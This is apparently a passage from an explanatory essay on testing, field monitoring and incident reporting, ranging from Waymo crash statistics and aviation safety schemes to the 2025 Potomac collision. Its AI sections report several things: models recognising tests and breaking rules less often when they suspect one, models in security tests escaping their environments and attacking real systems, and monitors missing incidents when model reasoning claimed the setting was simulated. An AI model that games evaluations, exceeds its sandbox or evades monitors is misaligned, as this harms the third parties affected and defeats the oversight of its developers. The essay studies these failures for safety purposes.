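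Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to judge how often they are involved in fatal crashes, and it does not report deaths separately. The low number of serious crashes is encouraging, because most things that prevent a serious injury should also prevent a death. But that category includes deaths, and about three crashes are too few to show what share are fatal. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, though it covers only crashes that humans have already had.

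The results are also specific to one company. According to Auto Service World, the insurance institute's researchers cautioned against drawing conclusions about all self-driving systems from cars that operate in tightly defined areas.

### The assumptions behind the number

The rule of three uses only the number of trials, so it gives the same answer whether or not the trials were well chosen. Anyone who applies it to future use assumes that the trials came from real conditions, that the system has not changed since, and that it behaves the same way in tests as in use.

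Waymo's freeway service is an example of a change in conditions, since both robotaxi comparisons leave out freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided, and it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

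Waymo's record on city streets was very weak evidence about freeway construction zones, so the incidents do not contradict it. More miles on city streets would have lowered the rule-of-three limit without making that limit more relevant to freeways.

Testers can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample. If night driving is twice as common in real use as in the trials, they can give the night results twice the weight. This fails when the trials contain no examples of a condition, because there are no results to weight. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the data on human drivers cover driving in snow.

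Waymo also changes its software often. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. On a strict view, only the current version's miles count. If a version drives 20 million miles without a death before it is replaced, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate in the 2016 calculation.

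This is probably too strict, since most of the software stays the same from one version to the next. Waymo defends pooling data across versions because splitting it would leave too few miles for each, and researchers have long pooled data this way for other safety technologies. Waymo also evaluates each new version separately before release. The pooled data can show whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but the separate evaluations are much better evidence of whether the current version is safe.

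A correction is also a change, and developers can only assume it has removed a fault until further use confirms it. Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones in May 2026, and the company made changes before gradually bringing back its freeway rides from late July. The November incidents showed that those changes had not been enough.

### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars violated the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced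 them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

No number of laboratory tests of the same kind would have revealed that the cars' emissions were different on the road. A thousand clean results would have supported a tight limit only on emissions in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them in ordinary traffic.

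Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often have features that real requests lack, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a convenient temptation to misbehave. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. This means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

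The researchers had asked the models directly, so the result does not show that a model would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models act on the answer. The two organisations gave models opportunities to break rules covertly and read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. Some of this reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to add or remove such remarks, the models broke the rules less often if they took the situation for a test than if they did not.

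The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. None of these studies can show how much a particular good result overstates how well a model behaves in use. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, repeating that test will keep producing good results. Developers can instead make tests more realistic, or compare results with records of real use, as the West Virginia researchers did.

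### Fault injection, stress tests and proof

In fault injection, testers cause a fault deliberately, for example by disconnecting a sensor or corrupting a message, and check whether the system copes. This can take far less time than waiting for a rare fault to occur on its own. Suppose a sensor fails once in 10 million hours and the aircraft is lost only if the software then mishandles the failure. If testers inject the failure 3,000 times under realistic conditions and the software handles it every time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one mishandled failure in 1,000. Combined with the sensor's failure rate, this limits losses from this cause to one in 10 billion hours. Establishing the same limit through flight alone would take 30 billion hours without such a loss.

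However, this limit applies to one route only. The testers have to think of each fault, know roughly how often it occurs, and inject it in the situations where it would really happen. The calculation does not cover faults missing from their list.

A stress test exposes a system to harsher conditions than it should meet in use. A steel beam that holds 20 tonnes will normally hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, so they regard stress testing it more as a way to find bugs than to measure reliability. Software usually fails on a particular combination of inputs, which need not involve a heavy load. CrowdStrike's sensor, for example, could have processed millions of rules with a wildcard in the 21st field and still crashed on the first rule with a particular value there.

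In a formal proof, engineers describe a program and a desired property mathematically, then prove that the property holds for every input the description allows, rather than testing a sample. For CrowdStrike, a useful property would have been that the sensor never reads past the end of a list. An attempt to prove this would have failed because the code allowed such reads, and the failure could have led the engineers to the missing value without anyone having to guess which field to test.

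A proof may contain mistakes, although computer checking makes them less likely. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that proof tools had improved but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They had pointed out in 1993 that proof has a more basic limit, because it concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

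The loss of Ariane 5 shows the limits of a correct proof. Engineers could have proved that the velocity value would always fit into 16 bits on Ariane 4's flight path, but this would not have saved Ariane 5, which flew a different path. They could also have proved that the guidance unit always shut down if the value did not fit, as its specification required. That shutdown left the rocket without guidance. To prevent the loss, someone had to specify a different property, for instance that the main computer must always receive usable flight data, and state the new trajectory correctly.

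Nobody can write a complete specification for a learned system, so proofs can cover only some of the requirements. For a self-driving car, engineers may be able to prove that a program separate from the learned system will always brake when the sensors report an obstacle within a certain distance, but not that the car recognises every pedestrian.

The design also affects how much engineers can prove. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if the designers plan for it, and that reliability calculations need few parts with simple interactions. For the car, this is a reason to keep the braking program small and separate from the network that interprets the camera images. The engineers can then check the braking program thoroughly, although it will still depend on sensors that can miss an obstacle.

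## Monitoring a system once it is in use

Monitoring means collecting and checking data on how a system behaves in real use. It continues for as long as the system runs, so it can catch faults that were too rare to appear in testing or that depend on conditions the testers left out.

The simplest form of monitoring is a limit check, which raises an alarm when a measurement passes a preset limit. An insulin pump might sound an alarm if it delivers more than a certain amount in an hour. Anomaly detection instead compares a system with its own usual behaviour. It might flag a pump that has started to deliver twice as much at night as it did last month, even though it has stayed within the hourly limit. A retrospective search uses stored records to answer a question that came up later. If a patient reports wrong doses after a battery change, the maker can search the records of its other pumps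 for the same pattern.

A limit check works only for a danger that someone has thought of. Anomaly detection works without a description of the danger, but it needs a reliable picture of what is normal. A retrospective search can answer a new question if someone kept the right data.

### Flight data monitoring

Many airlines analyse data from ordinary flights, not just from accidents. US airlines do this voluntarily. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how to run such a programme. The FAA still lists the guide as active.

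Sensors on the aircraft measure its speed, height, roll angle and many other quantities, most of them once a second. A recorder stores these measurements, sometimes for more than 2,000 quantities. Maintenance staff typically collect the recordings every 3 to 20 days, though some aircraft send them wirelessly.

Software on the ground then checks the measurements against limits the airline has chosen. It might flag every flight that banked more than 45 degrees, and treat a bank of 60 degrees or more as a higher risk. It might also flag any descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.

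A team that includes experienced pilots reviews the flags, because crossing a limit does not always mean that something went wrong. A sensor may have been faulty. An aircraft that switched to a parallel runway will also seem far off course if the software compares its position with the radio beam for the original runway.

Sometimes the team needs to ask the crew what happened. The software removes the crew's identity early on, and only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, can restore it, for a limited time. Nobody may contact a pilot about a flight unless the gatekeeper agrees. Under a US Department of Transportation rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Without these protections, pilots would have good reason to oppose the recording.

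Analysts can also use the same recordings for anomaly detection. By tracking the highest airspeed on final approach for every flight, including those that broke no limit, they can see whether a whole fleet is gradually coming in faster. They can also compare average descent rates by airport and aircraft type, which may reveal a pattern even when a pilot who made one steep but safe landing saw nothing worth reporting. If every type descends steeply at one airport, the approach there is probably the cause. If only one type does, analysts can look at the aircraft or its pilots' training. The FAA says that such combined data has been more useful for finding root causes than the detailed record of any single flight.

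The FAA said in its guide that these programmes could significantly reduce accident rates, citing foreign airlines' experience and several studies. This was a forecast, and the actual effect would be hard to measure because accidents are so rare.

### Software telemetry and automatic rollback

Flight data usually reaches analysts too late to help the flight that produced it. Software companies can react within minutes because a program can send out measurements of its behaviour, called telemetry, while it runs. Cloudflare's system, for example, automatically returns to an old version when telemetry indicates failure.

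Suppose a new version of a program handles 10,000 requests a minute, and one request in 1,000 normally fails for reasons unrelated to the new version. Each machine reports its requests and failures to a central system, which adds them up every minute. If the failures reach a set limit, the central system restores the old version and alerts an engineer.

The engineers expect about 10 failures a minute, but chance alone will sometimes produce more. The table shows the effect of different limits if failures occur independently. The last column gives the average time to detect a fault that raises the number of failures by half.

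| Limit (failures in a minute) | A needless rollback about every | Time to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 15 days | 1.5 hours |
| 30 | 7.5 years | 40 hours |

A fault that multiplied failures by ten would cross any of these limits within about a minute. In practice, failures come in bursts and vary with the time of day, so needless rollbacks would be more common than the table shows. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the old version alongside the new one and comparing the two, since a burst caused by something other than the new version should affect both.

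### The base-rate problem

False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose an AI model carries out a million runs, of which 10 are bad, and a detector catches 99 per cent of the bad runs but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 10 bad runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

This result surprises many people, because a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time sounds reliable. The detector does narrow the search, since a flagged run is about 100 times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random. But if a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all will take more than 800 hours.

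Reducing false alarms would help much more than making the detector more sensitive, since the detector already catches nearly every bad run. If it wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000 instead of one in 100, there would be about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 11 would be correct.

The usual solution is to screen runs in two stages. A quick first check covers every run, and a slower, more careful one examines only those the first has flagged. Suppose the second check flags 90 per cent of the bad runs that reach it and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 9 bad runs and 100 harmless ones, which they could read in a day or two.

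However, adding the second check raises the average number of bad runs missed from 0.1 to 1.1 out of 10. The second check cannot recover bad runs that the first did not flag, so developers usually want the first to flag even doubtful runs. These figures are also correct only if the two checks make mistakes independently, which is untrue if the same misleading text causes both to fail.

### Anthropic's search of stored transcripts

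In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for security tests in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real systems. The records came from tests, not customer use, but the models had been acting on live machines, and searching customer records would involve the same difficulties.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a first scan of 141,006 runs. The company began the scan on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. By the end of the month it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

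Even an accurate detector can find incidents only in the records it is given. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, the written records of what a model was told, wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

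Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second stage, Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

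The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. A person working full time and spending one minute on each transcript would need about 85 years to read the 9.2 million from the first stage, so Anthropic probably could not have reviewed them without a model.

The first stage was well chosen because a model that attacks a system over the internet will usually leave an address in the record. The second stage's reliability is harder to judge. It found all four known incidents, but a search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

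Anthropic also tested whether its regular offline monitor, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the first three incidents. In one, the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, this rose to about 50 per cent. In another incident, the monitor flagged the run only because the model wrote that it had caused harm, and it flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed. These results suggest that developers should check transcripts both with and without the reasoning.

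### Other published figures

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

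That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read properly. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and some that they had not reported. Comparing a monitor's alerts with independent reports is a good way to look for missed cases, but this comparison covers only behaviour that an employee noticed.

By October, OpenAI was using more stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

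Developers also monitor their customers for misuse. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This figure measures the scale of enforcement, but not how many bans were mistaken or how many offenders went undetected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

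### Events nobody imagined

People set alarms only for events they have thought of. Anthropic and the partner that built its tests believed that the tests had no internet access, so they had little reason to watch for it. When OpenAI's disclosure raised the question of internet access, Anthropic could start investigating within a day because the transcripts had been stored. This is a strong argument for keeping more data than the current alarms require.

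Anomaly detection can catch some events that nobody imagined, but only if they affect something that the system records. Oil vapour in the engine room of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have been a clear anomaly if an instrument there had measured it.

Monitoring can also fail unnoticed, because a monitor that is switched off raises no alarms, just like one that has found nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in monitoring like this, which was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Staff who later read some of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it did not know about. Operators can guard against such failures by regularly sending a known bad case through the monitor to check that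 it raises an alarm.

### Alarm fatigue and drift

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. In the base-rate example, a reviewer who dismissed all 10,000 flags unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every bad run. Too many genuine alarms at once can also overwhelm people, as happened to the operators at Three Mile Island.

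According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged some of the tasks used to train its models as flawed, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic says that in the spring problems had been arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them, though it does not blame fatigue for the mistakes. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

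Ranking flags by severity, as airlines do, lets reviewers spend most of their time on the worst ones. Operators can also mix known bad cases with the real ones to measure how many the reviewers catch. Even a correct alarm is of little use if nobody passes it on. The US congressman Casar notes that an OpenAI team saw a warning sign in late May 2026, but nobody escalated it as significant.

Alarms also become less useful as the system or its use changes, which engineers call drift. An airline that adds a mountain airport to its routes may see many more steep descents, none of them dangerous. Its analysts then have to revise the alarm limits, and in its guide the FAA expects them to keep doing so for as long as the programme runs.

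Automatically updating the picture of normal behaviour creates a different risk, that the monitor will miss a gradual change. Suppose a program's error rate grows by 1 per cent a day, and the monitor raises an alarm if the rate is 20 per cent higher than the day before. The alarm will never sound, even though the error rate will be about 38 times as high after a year. If the monitor also compared each day's rate with the rate on a fixed date, the alarm would sound within three weeks of that date.

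AI developers replace their models often, so a monitor that works well on one model may work less well on the next. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Privacy and delay

The most useful records are often the most private. Airlines give up useful information when they remove pilots' names from flight records, because once the gatekeeper can no longer link a record to its crew, nobody can ask them why they banked so steeply, for example.

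AI developers face the same conflict over conversations with customers. *Clio* describes a system that finds patterns across a million conversations with Claude without anyone reading the raw text. Such summaries show common uses well but are less suited to finding a single strange conversation. Outside researchers have even less to work with. In a 2026 pilot described in Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without receiving the transcripts. The data also excluded business customers on Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API plans, so the pilot could not show how models behaved with them.

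Monitoring may also detect harm too late to prevent it. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Before the summer of 2026, it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that reviews one transcript in ten will usually miss an event that happens once. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's own report, notes that Anthropic's offline monitors still cover some parts of its internal traffic at higher rates than others.

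To prevent harm, a monitor has to check each action before it takes effect, which makes false alarms much more disruptive. If a model takes 200 actions in a run and the monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, the monitor will interrupt about 87 per cent of harmless runs at least once. To interrupt only one harmless run in 100, it could wrongly block no more than about one action in 20,000.

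Anthropic already had filters that would have stopped the first three incidents. They block hacking by customers, and in each transcript they flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's turns. But the company does not use them in security tests, where hacking is the assigned task, because they would flag too much.

Anthropic's new live monitor looks only for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A model should rarely do either in a properly sealed test, so the monitor should raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic found that it reliably caught the behaviour in the recorded incidents, but engineers had built it after the first three of those incidents came to light.

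## Reporting incidents and acting on the reports

In April 2024, the crew of an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport passed over a helicopter they never saw. Their collision-avoidance display showed it about 300 feet below them and climbing slowly. One of the pilots told a confidential reporting scheme that air traffic control had given no warning of the helicopter, and suggested timing approaches to keep airliners away from helicopters flying along the Potomac River. The pilot's account appears in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a collision near the same airport nine months later.

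Radar can show how close two aircraft came, but it can't show that one crew never saw the other aircraft, or what a pilot thinks would make the approach safer. Reports can also cover events that leave no trace in any data. If a nurse picks up the wrong drug, reads the label and puts it back, only the nurse knows about the near miss. But reports depend on someone noticing the event, understanding it and being willing to describe it.

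### Choices in designing a scheme

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting scheme in terms of seven design choices. The last column of the table shows these choices for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which received the pilot's report.

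| Choice | Options | NASA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from events, or holding someone responsible | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Anyone in aviation, to NASA |
| Kind of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety |
| How far the event went | Hazard, hazard exposed to real conditions, near miss, harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
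| Legal force | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, action by a regulator | Sharing and publishing |

The goal of a reporting scheme largely determines the other choices in its design. The threat of a fine discourages people from admitting mistakes, which makes it harder for others to learn from them, but a regulator that wants to hold companies responsible needs names and penalties. Wei and Heim found that few schemes pursue both learning and accountability, and suggest that an industry may need a separate scheme for each.

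Mandatory reporting suits serious harm, which is hard to hide and may require the authorities to act quickly. US hospitals, airlines and makers of medical devices must report certain serious events. Most schemes for reporting near misses are voluntary. A law requiring people to report them would be hard to enforce, because often only the person involved knows that one occurred.

A mandatory reporting scheme needs a precise threshold, because companies have reason to interpret a vague one narrowly. When the US road safety agency was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the faults in question concerned safety. One of them later recalled cars for those faults.

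An anonymous report gives its writer the most protection, but nobody can ask the writer questions. In a confidential scheme, staff keep the writer's name long enough to call back, then remove it. Neither arrangement protects the writer completely, because colleagues may recognise the event.

Many schemes therefore also limit punishment. In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment, while recklessness still has consequences. In the Aviation Safety Action Programs that US airlines run, a committee of management, union and FAA representatives examines each report and rejects any that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline.

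A regulator that receives reports can order a company to fix a fault, but people may hesitate to confess to an organisation that can punish them. Wei and Heim add that regulators may not welcome reports that reflect badly on their own work. People may trust an agency without regulatory powers more readily, but it has to persuade someone else to act.

Collecting reports from several groups can help, because each may see a different part of a problem. At least ten other sources supplement the FAA's main system for reporting aircraft collisions with birds and other animals, and one study estimated that the FAA learns of 91 per cent of these collisions. Pesticides can harm people far from the sprayed field, so farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and hospitals contribute reports.

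The kind of incident affects how widely the organisers can share what they learn. A description of a confusing cockpit switch helps other pilots, but a detailed description of an unrepaired software flaw may also help attackers.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken their approach clearance as permission to descend, although the ground ahead was still too high to do so safely. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Similarly, the operators of Three Mile Island received no warning about a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

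The FAA agreed to fund a national reporting scheme after the crash. The agency recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting it with reports, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. It asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the scheme, which began operating on 15 April 1976.

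Federal rules forbid the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also encourages reporting through its ten-day rule. If pilots unintentionally break a regulation and report it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not fine them or suspend their licences. The rule does not cover deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name and sends it back, so the pilot has proof of reporting and NASA's files no longer contain the name.

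Specialists first screen each report for hazards and alert the organisations concerned if something looks urgent, but NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. The specialists then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, classify the result and add it to a public database. NASA also publishes a newsletter and holds monthly safety calls with the industry.

The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* now gives figures of more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million in total. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gave an expected total of about 243 alerts for that year, or roughly one for every 440 reports. Most reports are therefore useful mainly as part of a larger collection.

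Air traffic controllers also work under a mandatory scheme. If they suspect that two aircraft have come closer than the rules allow, they must report it to the FAA's own air traffic organisation by the end of their shift. This should capture events that a controller would prefer not to mention. However, because the scheme is built around the separation rules, it may miss dangerous situations in which nobody broke those rules.

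Copying the design of NASA's scheme does not guarantee success. The US railway regulator modelled a scheme on it and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation scheme's success partly to the FAA involving the industry from the start. They doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little technical information, would cooperate as readily.

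### Evidence that reporting reduces harm

Some of the clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

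The laws may have worked by making companies afraid of having to disclose a breach, so the study is weak evidence on whether companies learn from one another's reports. The effect of reporting is much harder to measure in aviation, where learning is the main purpose. NASA's scheme began across the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the FAA began requiring airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching ground, which would also have prevented crashes like TWA's. As with flight data monitoring, accidents are too rare for an effect to show quickly. Researchers cannot count reported incidents instead, because a successful scheme makes people report more of them.

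The evidence for individual steps in the process is better. Reports have revealed hazards that other sources missed, and companies have changed their procedures after learning of them. It seems very likely that some of these changes prevented accidents, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

### What the number of reports measures

The number of reports depends on the number of events and the share that people report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 near misses in a year and staff report 10 per cent of them, or 100. The next year there are 800 near misses, but staff report 25 per cent, or 200. The number of reports has doubled even though the hospital has become safer.

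Organisations often treat a rise in incident reports as good news and a fall as bad news. When reports to NASA rose sharply in 2023, the agency called it a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026), a US Air Force article, treats a fall from 688 reports to a projected 543 as a cause for concern. Both interpretations are reasonable, but if more reports are always good news, the total cannot also measure danger. The total also depends on the amount of activity. NASA received 39 per cent fewer reports in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, than in 2019 (NASA, 2021).

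If two groups report separately, the overlap between their reports gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose nurses report 100 drug mix-ups, pharmacists report 50, and 10 appear in both sets. The nurses reported a fifth of the mix-ups that the pharmacists reported. If they also reported a fifth of all mix-ups, there were about 500 in total. The true number is probably higher, because both groups are more likely to report the serious cases.

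In 1931, the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

Later figures do not support a fixed ratio. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent caused minor harm and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. The ratio also depends on how one defines a near miss. In a little over three years before the 2025 collision near Reagan National, radar recorded 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters under a broad definition and 85 under a narrow one.

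Minor and serious accidents may also have different causes. BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of recorded injuries in 2004, but the next year an explosion there killed 15 people. Handrails and safety shoes prevent many small injuries but do not stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. Near misses that share a cause with serious accidents are still worth studying because they are far more common.

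### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River while its pilot took an annual test with night-vision goggles. American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. At 8:48 pm they collided over the river about half a mile from the airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

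Jennifer Homendy presented the NTSB's analysis of the accident to a Senate committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Investigators found no evidence of structural, system or engine failure in either aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, a published path with a 200-foot altitude limit. Even at that height, a helicopter over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent to runway 33, and closer if it flew further out over the water. Several Army pilots had assumed that the published heights kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes for that purpose. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and agrees to keep away from it.

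That night, a controller asked the jet to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took it across the helicopter's path. One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, a total of 12 aircraft by the last minute and a half before the collision. The helicopter crew twice said that they could see the jet, but the NTSB concluded that they did not know a collision was coming. When the controller told them to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone key, which blocked the words. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the impact, but it does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below 900 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

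Warnings of such a collision had accumulated for years in several databases.

| Source | Period | Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 of 520 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports |
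| Reports to NASA | 1988 – 2024 | 33 reports |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | None |
| Radar | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 encounters in 944,179 airline operations |

In each of the 15,214 encounters, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Analysts compiled these figures from radar data only after the accident. Reports from pilots and controllers contained much of the explanation. They had described helicopters above their height limit, confusion around runway 33, missed warnings and the difficulty of handling airliners and helicopters from one controller position.

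The FAA already had an automatic system that flagged risky encounters for review. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 around the airport, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) reported an explanation from Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data. She said at a public meeting that the pattern was missed because the FAA had largely reviewed events one at a time, asking whether anyone had broken a rule.

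No organisation outside the FAA was well placed to see the pattern. PSA had no access to the radar counts. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, noted that helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision warning. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, although military policy required it to. An Army witness said requests to fund the monitoring had failed. Later analysis of radar data found that about half the helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once.

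Army pilots hardly used their own reporting schemes. The brigade's safety manager said its pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The pilots told investigators they felt comfortable raising concerns, so fear does not seem to have been the main reason. The NTSB recommended a survey to find out what was stopping them. It cited research in which pilots blamed the effort involved, possible consequences for themselves and doubts that a report would change anything.

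The evidence on whether staff at the control tower were afraid to report problems is mixed. A former quality control specialist said managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She also described retaliation against her for raising problems, and some other FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation too. However, controllers said they were comfortable using their voluntary reporting scheme, and they had filed about 40 reports a year. The claim that managers discouraged reports rests mainly on one witness, who had left the tower three years before the collision.

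After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of the tower's controllers proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport. The group made further proposals in later years. The FAA did not adopt them, and members recalled receiving little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its charting rules used "hotspot" only for places on the ground. FAA rules required a review of the routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried one out.

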